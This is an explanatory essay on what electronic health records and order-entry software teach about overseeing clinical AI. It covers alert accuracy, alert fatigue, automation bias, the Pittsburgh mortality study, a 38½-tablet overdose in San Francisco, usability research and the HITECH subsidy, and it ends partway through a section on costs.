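# What Electronic Health Records Teach About Overseeing Clinical AI

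## What electronic health records are and what they were expected to do

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps patients' records, orders tests and drugs, and produces bills. It replaced the paper chart and holds much the same information: diagnoses, medicines, vital signs, vaccinations, laboratory results, X-ray reports and the notes clinicians write after each visit. The share of American hospitals with an EHR rose from fewer than 1 in 10 in 2009 to more than 9 in 10 a decade later, according to *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* (Brynjolfsson and Wachter, 2023).

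Supporters of electronic health records expected them to make medicine safer and cheaper. Hospitals are now adding artificial intelligence to these records with similar expectations. Some programs predict which patients will become dangerously ill, others draft replies to patients' messages, and AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. Before these programs arrived, clinicians had worked for years with software that checked their orders, and researchers had measured many of its effects.

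### One prescription, from the screen to the patient

Suppose a man of 70 enters hospital with a severe infection and weak kidneys. His doctor chooses gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. She orders it through computerised order entry, the part of the record system where clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments.

PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on a US federal health agency's patient-safety site, divides the path of a prescription into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. With paper orders, a doctor wrote the drug, dose and frequency by hand, and the pharmacy had to read her handwriting. With computerized entry, she picks the drug from a list, the software fills in a usual dose, and the pharmacy receives a legible, complete order. In one classic study of hospital patients, about 90 per cent of medication errors arose in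 the first two steps, ordering and transcribing.

Before the doctor's order is sent, a second piece of software checks it against the rest of the record. This software is called clinical decision support, and it gives a clinician advice or a warning about a particular patient. It can look for allergies, interactions with the patient's other drugs, and laboratory results that make the drug risky. Here it finds a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, and a warning fills the screen. The warning is an interruptive alert because the doctor cannot continue until she responds. She can cancel the drug, or proceed and give a reason. Proceeding against an alert or recommendation is called an override, whether or not the clinician is right to do it. She might well be right in this case, because the infection could kill the man within days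 and she can test his kidneys every morning.

The pharmacist then checks again for allergies and interactions and releases the drug. A nurse gives it to the patient, and in many hospitals first scans a barcode to confirm that the drug and patient match. Some decision support also checks for missing orders, such as a drug to prevent blood clots after a joint replacement.

### The promise of fewer errors

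The evidence that made order entry famous came from a single large hospital. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates and colleagues (1998) counted serious medication errors on six medical and surgical units over six months before the hospital introduced order entry and nine months once it was in use. They included only errors that reached a patient and either caused injury or could have. Such errors fell by 55 per cent, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). In the second period, half the units, chosen at random, also had a team programme that gave pharmacists a new role, but it added no benefit.

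That 55 per cent combines two different results. Errors that could have hurt someone but did not fell by 84 per cent, from 5.99 to 0.98. Preventable injuries fell by only 17 per cent, from 4.69 to 3.88, and chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time (P = .37). About six-sevenths of the improvement came from errors that had harmed nobody. Injuries may have fallen a little, but the study could not show it. The before-and-after comparison also could not rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital, since the random assignment applied only to the team programme.

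Researchers describe this gap by distinguishing process measures, which record what clinicians did, such as how many faulty orders they sent, from outcome measures, which record what happened to patients. Process measures usually change first and are easier to collect, so it is tempting to treat them as proof of benefit. Later evidence on order entry resembles the 1998 results. PSNet cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which order entry cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48 per cent, or more than 17 million errors a year across American hospitals, while other reviews found no reliable reduction in harm to patients. One explanation is that order entry without decision support catches mostly trivial errors. Another is that much of the harm begins later, when pharmacists dispense drugs and nurses give them. Better decision support would help with the first problem but do little about the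 second.

### The promise of savings

In 2005, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at the research institute RAND, estimated that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion of that would come from efficiency once 90 per cent of hospitals and doctors' offices had adopted the systems, which the researchers expected to take fifteen years. The largest efficiency savings were from shorter hospital stays, at almost $35 billion, and nurses' time, at about $14 billion. Safety would save much less, with about $1 billion a year from avoiding 200,000 drug injuries in hospitals and $3.5 billion from avoiding two million outside them. Better prevention and management of chronic disease might double the total. *Health Information Technology*, a summary for policymakers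 by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), put the cost at around $8 billion a year.

The team produced these figures by collecting published reports of what record systems had achieved, scaling the effects up to the whole country, and simulating adoption year by year. They used "potential" savings to mean those that could occur if providers adopted connected systems widely, used them effectively and changed the way they worked.

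Much of the forecast depends on the decision by Hillestad and colleagues to blame poor or unfinished implementation wherever a published report found that a system had no effect or a bad one. In their notes they cite *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel and colleagues, 2005), which studied prescribing errors that order entry itself made more likely, but they assume that a carefully redesigned process would avoid the problem. The forecast therefore leaves out hospitals that install ordinary software in the ordinary way and gain little. Five companies sponsored the work, including Cerner and General Electric, which sold such systems. In their defence, the researchers left out several possible benefits, such as lower malpractice costs. They also stated their conditions openly, though readers who remembered only the $81 billion figure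 missed them.

RAND also warned that doctors and hospitals would buy the systems, but most of the savings would go to whoever paid for care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would save about $23 billion a year, and private insurers $31 billion. A hospital that prevents a drug injury also loses the income from the longer stay. RAND concluded that government should step in, possibly with subsidies. Congress voted for incentive payments in 2009, but in 2023 Brynjolfsson and Wachter still found the evidence on productivity mixed.

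### Why saved time may not become output

Hillestad and colleagues at RAND define an efficiency saving as doing the same work with fewer resources, so software that saves a nurse an hour does not meet the definition by itself. The hospital saves money only if it then pays for fewer hours of nursing, and it produces more only if the nurse uses the hour to care for more patients. She may instead give her current patients more attention or go home on time, which are both worth something but don't count as output. Hillestad and colleagues acknowledged that some of their savings would require cuts in resources, and that providers might spend the gains on better care.

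Output is hard to measure in medicine. American health systems commonly count and pay for physicians' billed work in work relative value units (wRVUs). If a doctor's wRVUs rise after she gets an AI scribe, she may be treating more patients or billing more for the same ones.

Economists had seen a similar puzzle in the wider economy and called it the productivity paradox of information technology. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, while businesses were buying many computers, and by more than 2.5 per cent a year after that. The usual explanation is that a new general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms redesign their work around it and retrain their staff (Wladawsky-Berger). RAND's *Productivity Gains from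 Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012) applied this explanation to medicine and argued that health care would have to do more than digitise its paper routines. The analysis behind it, *Unraveling the IT Productivity Paradox* (Jones, Heaton and colleagues, 2012), added that measuring some of the gains might require new tools.

The explanation fits the history well, but it can excuse almost any disappointment, since someone can always say that the reorganisation is not finished. The gains are also not guaranteed. Hillestad and colleagues point to the hotel industry of the late 1990s, which invested in computers, underused them and saw no sizeable rise in productivity. The explanation is more useful when it includes an estimate of how long the gains will take. Brynjolfsson and Wachter argued that for generative AI, a delay once measured in decades might shrink to five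 or ten years, because the technology is easy to use, runs on computers that hospitals already own and improves fast.

### How often a warning is right

Electronic health records were expected to improve safety largely through warnings, which help only if they are right often enough for busy doctors to take them seriously. The standard measures of accuracy come from medical testing. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* defines sensitivity as the share of real problems that a test flags, and specificity as the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Making a test more sensitive usually makes it less specific.

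A doctor facing an alert needs a different number, because she does not yet know whether the problem is real. She needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The same quantity in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (how common the problem is) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

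In a hypothetical hospital, doctors enter 10,000 drug orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The checking software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of the dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 8 per cent. If 1,000 of the orders were dangerous, the same software would have a PPV of 50 per cent. A vendor can therefore report a product's sensitivity and specificity truthfully even when its alerts at a particular hospital are nearly always wrong.

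In this example, a doctor who judged every alert in the hospital perfectly would override 92 per cent of them. A high override rate, which studies of drug alerts tend to find, therefore does not by itself show that doctors are careless.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many trivial alerts may become desensitised and miss the critical ones too, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). In one study, primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts a day. PSNet's suggestions include removing unimportant alerts and letting only severe ones interrupt clinicians.

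Alert fatigue has proved hard to measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explained how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. Most reported the number of alerts shown and the number that clinicians overrode or accepted. The paper proposes a stricter test, requiring a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. The distinction affects how to fix the problem. If doctors ignore one kind of alert because its wording hides how serious the danger is, cutting the number of alerts will not help and may remove some that were needed.

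### Software checking clinicians, and clinicians checking software

The gentamicin alert is software that checks a doctor's decision for mistakes. An AI scribe reverses these roles, because the program writes the note and the doctor checks it. Hospitals call the second arrangement a clinician in the loop, meaning that a clinician must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect.

The typical weakness of a human checker is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) with 120 Australian medical students in their last two years. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, and every case contained one drug that would seriously endanger the patient. The software flagged the dangerous drug in some cases,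 missed it and flagged a safe one in others, and gave no help in the rest.

Without the software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49 per cent of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8 per cent. When the software did not flag the danger, the figure rose to 78 per cent, because the students took the lack of an alert to mean the drug was safe. False alerts led them to leave out the safe drug in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent without the software. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and had put a drug reference within easy reach. The participants were students in a simulation, so the exact percentages may not apply to practising doctors on a ward.

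Those students obeyed false alerts that experienced doctors might have dismissed without reading. The system had not given them useless warnings before, and the researchers had described its alerts as highly accurate. Alert fatigue and automation bias are opposite errors, and a hospital that reduces one can increase the other. If it turns off weak alerts so that doctors pay more attention to the rest, the software will miss more of the dangerous orders, and doctors who trust it will be less likely to catch them. The experiment also makes it harder to separate the software's oversight of doctors from doctors' oversight of the software. Doctors judge the software's work when they respond to an alert, and they also do so, without noticing, when they rely on the absence of one.

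For the same reason, the accuracy of a program tested alone poorly predicts how well a clinician will do with it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed trials that tested clinicians and programs together. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis with GPT-4, now an old model, the model alone scored 92 per cent, while physicians scored 76 per cent with access to it and 74 per cent without.

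## Ordering software that harmed patients in Pittsburgh and San Francisco

Between 2002 and 2007, children's hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Palo Alto replaced paper orders with software from the same company, Cerner. In Pittsburgh, the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled in the five months after the switch. Mortality did not rise in Seattle, and it fell in Palo Alto. In 2013, a San Francisco hospital using software from Cerner's rival Epic gave a boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, although the order had passed several checks meant to catch such a mistake.

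### Pittsburgh: treatment that started later

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh took in many very sick children from smaller hospitals, and its transport team collected more than 1,000 patients a year. In October 2002 the hospital switched to computerised ordering throughout the building in six days. It wanted to be one of the first American children's hospitals to enter every order by computer.

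*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the software had saved lives. The study used the records of 1,942 transferred children from the 13 months before the switch and the 5 months after it. Their mean age was nine months. Before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80 per cent), and after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57 per cent). At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 children would have died, roughly 21 fewer than did.

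After Han and colleagues adjusted for differences in severity of illness and other risks, the odds of death were still 3.28 times as high after the switch (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The five months ran from October to March, when the mix of illnesses differs from the rest of the year. *Code Pink* (2006), a review of the study in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the increase remained in a comparison with the same five months a year earlier.

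Han and colleagues suspected that the new system harmed patients by delaying treatment. Under the old system, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, so the drugs could be ready on arrival. The new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered, and the doctor then had to enter each one on screen. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's main authors, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, whereas a handwritten order took seconds. (CPOE stands for computerised physician or provider order entry.) The hospital also lacked working order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for common situations.

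Next, a nurse had to activate the order and a pharmacist had to process it. Nurses used to take urgent drugs from a dispensing cabinet near the bedside and prepare them immediately, but now they had to wait for these steps. If the child got worse after the first drug, the doctor could not always order another, because the software locked the record while the pharmacist was using it. Sometimes the computers froze. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at screens and less at the bedside, where they might have noticed a child getting worse.

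Several of these steps are meant to catch mistakes, and most patients lose little by waiting a few more minutes for a drug. But a baby in shock may be harmed more by the delay than by the errors these steps prevent. Carcillo thought that the software probably worked well for patients who did not need drugs urgently, and that hospitals should evaluate it separately for each setting.

Counting medication errors would not have revealed the problem. The Hospitalist's review noted that an earlier study at the same hospital had found significantly fewer drug injuries after the software was introduced. Both findings could be true, because a hospital that gives fewer wrong drugs can still give patients their medication too late.

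It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter to the journal, lists five changes that happened together: the hospital stopped accepting orders before patients arrived, moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, separated nurses from doctors during ordering, changed staff roles, and introduced the software. A hospital could make the first four while still using paper. But Pittsburgh made them to fit the software, so it seems fair to count them among the effects of installing it, if not of the program itself.

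### Seattle and Stanford, with the same supplier

The studies from the other two hospitals compared different patients over different periods.

| Hospital | Software launched | Patients compared | Period before and after | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2002 | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 13 months, 5 months | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | 2003 | 2,533 children in intensive care | 13 months, 13 months | 4.22% | 3.46% |
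| Stanford | 2007 | About 97,500 discharges, whole hospital except obstetrics | Almost 7 years, 18 months | 1.01% | 0.72% |

*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reported a small fall in deaths in Seattle that could easily be chance. Only 284 of the patients had come from other hospitals, the group that had fared badly in Pittsburgh. Their death rate went from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent, or about 12 deaths before the launch and 10 after it. These are too few deaths to rule out a moderate increase, although a rough calculation suggests that an increase as large as Pittsburgh's is unlikely.

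Seattle had the advantage of launching second. Del Beccaro and colleagues reported that leaders from the two hospitals worked together before the Seattle launch, and the team credited the result to careful design, installation and support.

Stanford had even more to learn from, because its project began in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh paper came out. Christopher Longhurst, the doctor in charge of the hospital's information systems, described the preparation in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010). The hospital spent 18 months planning and redesigning its work. Before the launch, staff ran the software alongside the paper process, because scripted tests with invented patients would not show how it behaved on a working ward. They built 300 order sets and turned off most of the supplier's alerts. They kept the alerts that checked dose ranges and sent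 drug interaction warnings to pharmacists instead of doctors.

Stanford addressed the fault that Pittsburgh had found by keeping drug orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months, because it could not register the babies fast enough for doctors to order by computer. Carcillo had wanted a similar alternative for urgent cases, but he expected hospital managers to reply that they might as well not have the system.

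Longhurst's team found that deaths fell by 20 per cent after adjustment, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 40 per cent, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford acknowledged in its press release, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), that other improvements in care may have contributed.

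Hospitals usually buy ordering software to prevent drug injuries, but these did not fall significantly at Stanford. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst said that they had already been rare, partly because the hospital used standard order sets on paper. But urgent drugs, scans and laboratory tests came sooner after being ordered. He said this, along with easier access to nurses' notes, might help explain the fall in deaths. If he and Carcillo are both right, the software affected survival mainly by speeding up care at Stanford and slowing it down in Pittsburgh.

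Critics of the Pittsburgh launch often pointed to the six-day switch. Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, was surprised by it, and also that staff had been trained three months earlier, long enough to forget much of what they learned. But Stanford also switched the whole hospital at once. *Decreased in-hospital mortality rate following implementation of a comprehensive electronic medical record* describes a paediatric teaching hospital that did the same, and its death rate was 22 per cent lower in the two years after the launch than in the two years before. A sudden switch can therefore go well, and the preparation before it probably matters more than its speed.

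Longhurst drew a stronger conclusion, that the software matters less than how a hospital installs it. He pointed to simulated safety tests in which the six best hospitals used six different suppliers. His conclusion is convenient for suppliers, whose contracts often limited their liability, and it understates their responsibility. If a product is safe only after 18 months of work by specialists, the need for that work is a weakness of the product. Longhurst also warned that there were too few experienced people to install such systems everywhere at once, and that federal incentives were encouraging hospitals to install them quickly instead of properly.

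### How far before-and-after studies can settle the matter

All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so, like the 1998 study of order entry, they cannot separate the software's effects from those of other changes at the time. Stanford compared 18 months with a baseline going back to January 2001, and any steady improvement in children's medicine over those years would make the software look better. Pittsburgh's result covers only five months with the software, so a run of unusually bad cases or confusion over the new system could account for much of it. Longhurst said that the extra deaths in Pittsburgh all came in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed the increase.

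Seven specialists from the United States and Europe tried to reconcile the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies in Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*. They judged the studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the installations differed so much. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from a single failure or a few successes.

Further studies have only slightly clarified how electronic records affect deaths. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 systematic review, covered 54 assessments of this question. Deaths fell significantly in 23, rose significantly in 2, and showed no significant change in 29. These results make it unlikely that electronic records generally increase deaths, but they do not show that the records generally save lives. Hospitals with good results may be more likely to publish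 them, and the count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones.

The evidence on drug injuries has a similar limitation. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper, a more encouraging result than that of the first study, from 1998. But only six of its 16 studies measured injuries, 13 were before-and-after comparisons, and the researchers excluded studies of children.

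A stronger design would introduce the software to wards in random order and compare wards that had it with wards still waiting. Morgan noted that some people had called randomised trials of order entry unethical because they believed order entry was plainly better than paper. He thought the Pittsburgh deaths were a reason to reconsider.

The increase in deaths in Pittsburgh was more likely than not a real effect of the changes, because it was large, it remained after adjustment for severity, and delays in care can clearly lead to death. Han and colleagues were also looking for a benefit, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their result. But their data cannot show which of the changes caused the harm. They stated that their design did not allow conclusions about cause and effect, and that their findings might not apply to the rest of the hospital.

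### San Francisco: one tablet becomes 38½

The overdose in San Francisco is a single case, so it cannot show how often ordering software harms patients, but it is useful because almost every step is known. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed it in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), with the permission of the hospital, the staff, the boy and his mother.

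The patient was 16 and had a rare genetic disease that affected his bowels. In July 2013 he entered the university's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took Septra, a common antibiotic, in tablets containing 160 milligrams of its ingredient trimethoprim, and he needed one tablet that evening.

The hospital required doctors to order drugs by body weight for any child under 40 kilograms, and the boy weighed 38.6. His doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the software converted to 193 milligrams. No tablet contains that amount, and the closest was the 160-milligram tablet he already took. Under hospital policy, the pharmacist could not round a dose by more than 5 per cent on his own authority, and rounding to 160 milligrams would have reduced this one by 17 per cent, so he messaged the doctor and asked her to reorder 160 milligrams.

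She opened the order and typed 160, but the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software did the multiplication:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

The first order was harmless. The overdose came from correcting it to follow a rounding rule. On the order form, the same number could mean two doses, one almost 39 times the other. A doctor writing "160 mg" on paper might have made another mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point, but could not have made this one.

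The software detected the overdose and displayed an alert, which the doctor dismissed. Clinicians there, as elsewhere, often overrode alerts because there were so many. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) reports nearly 340,000 overrides in three years at another institution. The system also failed to distinguish serious errors from minor ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). A warning about 39 times the right dose looked much like one about a slight overdose. The software had already calculated the dose, so it had the information to make the more dangerous warning look different.

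The corrected order went back to the pharmacist who had requested it. He expected to see 160 and did. He received an alert too, and dismissed it. He had already decided what the right answer was and was checking that the doctor had followed his instructions, although his review was formally a second opinion by a trained specialist. A pharmacist new to the case would have been more likely to read the units.

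The order then went to a robot that picked and packed the tablets. The robot was designed to match orders and had no means of judging whether they made sense, so it supplied exactly what this one specified. A physician who blogs under the pseudonym Skeptical Scalpel argued in *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) that a pharmacist who had to count out 38½ tablets for one dose would very probably have stopped. Nobody had listed noticing absurd orders as a duty of the person who counted tablets, so nobody replaced that check when the robot took over.

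The nurse was working on a ward that was not her usual one. The number of tablets seemed odd to her, so she scanned the barcode to check. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the scan confirmed the intended dose was that large, and she wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. But the scan only compares the package with the order, and the order was wrong. Her doubts were the best check left in the process, and she set them aside because of the scan.

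The boy swallowed all the tablets. He became anxious and mildly confused and complained of numbness and tingling, which first alerted the staff that something was wrong (The Hospitalist, *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, 2016). Hours after the dose he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The checks in San Francisco were far from independent. Neither the robot nor the barcode scanner tested whether the order was correct, and the pharmacist assumed that his own earlier decision was. The nurse treated the scan as evidence that others had already checked the dose, much as the students in the Lyell experiment treated the absence of an alert as evidence that a drug was safe. If four checks each missed one error in ten and failed independently, only one error in 10,000 would reach a patient. But in San Francisco, even a fifth check would have added almost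 no protection if it also started from the order. A hard limit on the dose might have worked because it would have compared the order with what a person can safely take, although such a limit can also block the rare patient who needs an unusual dose.

### Errors that ordering software makes easier

Eight years before the overdose, *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* described how ordering software could produce mistakes of this general kind. The sociologist Ross Koppel and his colleagues studied a teaching hospital in Philadelphia from 2002 to 2004 for the paper. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, ran five focus groups, interviewed 32 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, and followed staff as they worked. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

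Some errors occurred because the ordering screen listed the doses that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the pharmacy bought a drug only in 10-milligram tablets, a doctor could easily assume that 10 milligrams was a normal dose. Doctors also ordered new drugs without cancelling old ones, because seeing all of one patient's drugs could take as many as 20 screens. Patients' names appeared close together in small type and were missing from some screens, which led doctors to prescribe for the wrong person. A doctor could also prescribe for the wrong person by starting work at a computer where a colleague was still logged in.

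The study quickly drew criticism, reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005). The system dated from the late 1960s, its maker no longer sold it, and the hospital had since replaced it. David Bates, whose 1998 study had made order entry famous, objected that the researchers "did not measure whether or not CPOE increased or decreased error rates". He was right, so the study cannot show whether the hospital would have been safer with paper. Three-quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing each type of problem, at rates that suggested it happened at least weekly, but these were recollections, not counts of actual errors.

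Koppel accepted that newer systems had fixed many of the old faults, but he replied that they had introduced new ones and that he had seen the same patterns at hospitals with newer software. The San Francisco overdose, which happened on a modern system from a leading supplier, supports his point. Bates also thought that new software could create errors and needed checking after installation, so the two men largely agreed about what hospitals should do.

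Later studies used safety reports, which staff file when something goes wrong. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use medical equipment and software, and his colleagues analysed 9,000 such reports about children. Healthcare Dive reported that 36 per cent involved a drug error linked to the usability of the record system, and almost a fifth of those may have harmed the patient. The most common error was the wrong dose, and the most common usability problems were poor feedback from the system and confusing displays. Staff report only some errors, so these figures show the mix of reported problems, not how often they occur.

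Orders can also fail to reach their destination, which was one of the most frequent problems among 2,522 reports in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*. This happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Spokane, Washington, after the department installed Cerner's record system there in October 2020. When the software could not match an order to a valid destination, it sent the order to an "unknown queue" that nobody was monitoring, and did not alert the clinician. The department's Inspector General reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care had failed to reach their destinations in about eight months, and that the department's own reviewers had linked the queue to 149 cases of harm. In one case, a homeless man at risk of suicide missed a psychiatric appointment because the order for it never arrived,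 and he later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. The department stopped most further launches in April 2023. It planned to resume at 13 hospitals in 2026, starting with four in Michigan in April.

### The same task at four sites

If installation matters as much as Longhurst believed, doctors using the same supplier's software at different hospitals should get different results. Ratwani and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, which covered four health systems, two using Epic and two using Cerner. At each, 12 to 15 emergency doctors worked through the same six invented cases on their own hospital's system while the researchers recorded their screens, keystrokes and clicks.

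For some tasks, the average time differed ninefold between sites and the number of clicks eightfold. On the hardest task, ordering a steroid in gradually decreasing doses, about one doctor in six made an error at the best site and half did at the worst. The exact error rates are uncertain because each site had so few doctors that one person's mistake changes the rate by seven or eight percentage points. The ninefold difference in time is harder to attribute to chance. The doctors were experienced users doing ordinary work, and a hospital that had seen only its own system could not have known that doctors elsewhere finished the same order in a fraction of the time.

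Doctors know that the software is hard to use, even if they cannot see how it compares with the software at other hospitals. Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, asked 870 American physicians to rate their record systems on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 45.9, in the bottom 9 per cent of more than 1,300 earlier studies of products from other industries. For comparison, MDedge listed scores of 57 for Microsoft Excel, 82 for Amazon, 87 for microwave ovens and 93 for Google search.

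Doctors who rated their system's usability higher were less likely to be burned out. Each extra point was associated with 3 per cent lower odds of burnout, after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, hours worked and several other factors. If that relationship is constant along the scale, a score 10 points higher would correspond to about 26 per cent lower odds. But the survey questioned doctors only once, and exhausted doctors may judge any software more harshly. Only 17 per cent of the doctors invited to the main survey completed it, and those with strong feelings about their work may have been more willing to reply. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that doctors rate usability low than that better software would reduce burnout.

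*Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians*, a 2024 survey, found that doctors were more likely to be very satisfied with their system if it made information easy to find, fitted the way they worked, gave useful alerts and made data easy to enter. Ease of finding information had the strongest association, at 14 percentage points. The readability of the text and the amount of information on each screen made no detectable difference, so a supplier could make every screen look cleaner without making doctors much more satisfied.

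## The United States subsidy for electronic records and doctors' productivity

The federal incentives that worried Longhurst came from the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. Congress set aside roughly $30 billion to persuade hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records, four years after RAND forecast large savings from these records. Nearly every hospital now has them, but the savings are hard to find. American doctors spend almost six hours in the software for every eight hours of appointments.

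### What the Act paid for

The Act subsidised the purchase of record systems, changed reimbursement rules and provided technical help, according to *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, a 2021 review of medical and economic research by Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen. To receive the money, hospitals and doctors had to show "meaningful use" of their systems, which meant using them while treating patients and turning on decision support, including drug interaction alerts. *Does Health IT Reduce Costs or Not*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, notes that the rules also required providers to exchange more records with each other. From 2015, hospitals in the Medicare part of the programme faced financial penalties if they fell short. Small and rural hospitals were the furthest behind, according to AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges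 Persist*.

Fewer than 2 per cent of hospitals would have met the criteria before the Act. By 2014, 97 per cent of the hospitals that reported their status had certified technology.

Some hospitals would have bought the software without the subsidy, so Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015 (Health Data Management, *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). Among eligible hospitals, the share with an electronic record grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the share grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The payments therefore seem to have added about eight points a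 year. The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals did not provide general acute care and started with almost no electronic records, but it would take a large hidden difference between the groups to explain a gap of that size.

Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress (2017) that the subsidy might not feel like money well spent yet, but that it would in another decade.

### The verdict on the RAND forecast

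RAND researchers Kellermann and Jones (2013) revisited their colleagues' forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology*, while hospitals were still installing the systems. They judged that quality and efficiency had improved only marginally, if at all. National health spending had meanwhile grown from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion.

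The rise in spending proves little. The forecast saving of $81 billion a year is about 3 per cent of $2.8 trillion, so spending could have grown almost as much even if every dollar of the saving had arrived. The original team had also allowed fifteen years for adoption. It is more revealing to check the conditions that Hillestad and colleagues had attached to their figure, and Kellermann and Jones found that none of them held:

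- Record systems were supposed to be connected. In practice they resembled frequent-flier cards, which work with one airline, more than bank cards, which work in any cash machine.
- Adoption was supposed to be wide, but only about 40 per cent of doctors and 27 per cent of hospitals had even a basic system.
- Clinicians were supposed to use the software effectively, but few of them liked it and many had not put in the effort to master it.
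- Health care was supposed to change the way it worked. Most providers still received a fee for each service, so they had little reason to provide fewer.

Kellermann and Jones concluded that the original analysis was sound and that the benefits would come once the conditions were met. This defence is too generous, because they also credit the forecast with helping to energise the federal push for adoption. People who use a forecast to promote adoption need to know what will happen when hospitals buy the software, including how likely the other conditions are to be met. Within a few years the subsidy had met the condition on adoption, but it had much less effect on the other three, and no large saving followed. The $81 billion may still be a fair estimate of what a reorganised health system could save, but it was a poor prediction of what the subsidy would save.

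### What happened to costs, deaths and output

Hospitals adopted electronic records in different years, so economists can estimate the effects. They take the change at a hospital that has just adopted a system and subtract the change over the same period at hospitals that have not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the hospitals. It can still mislead if a hospital buys software while making other improvements.

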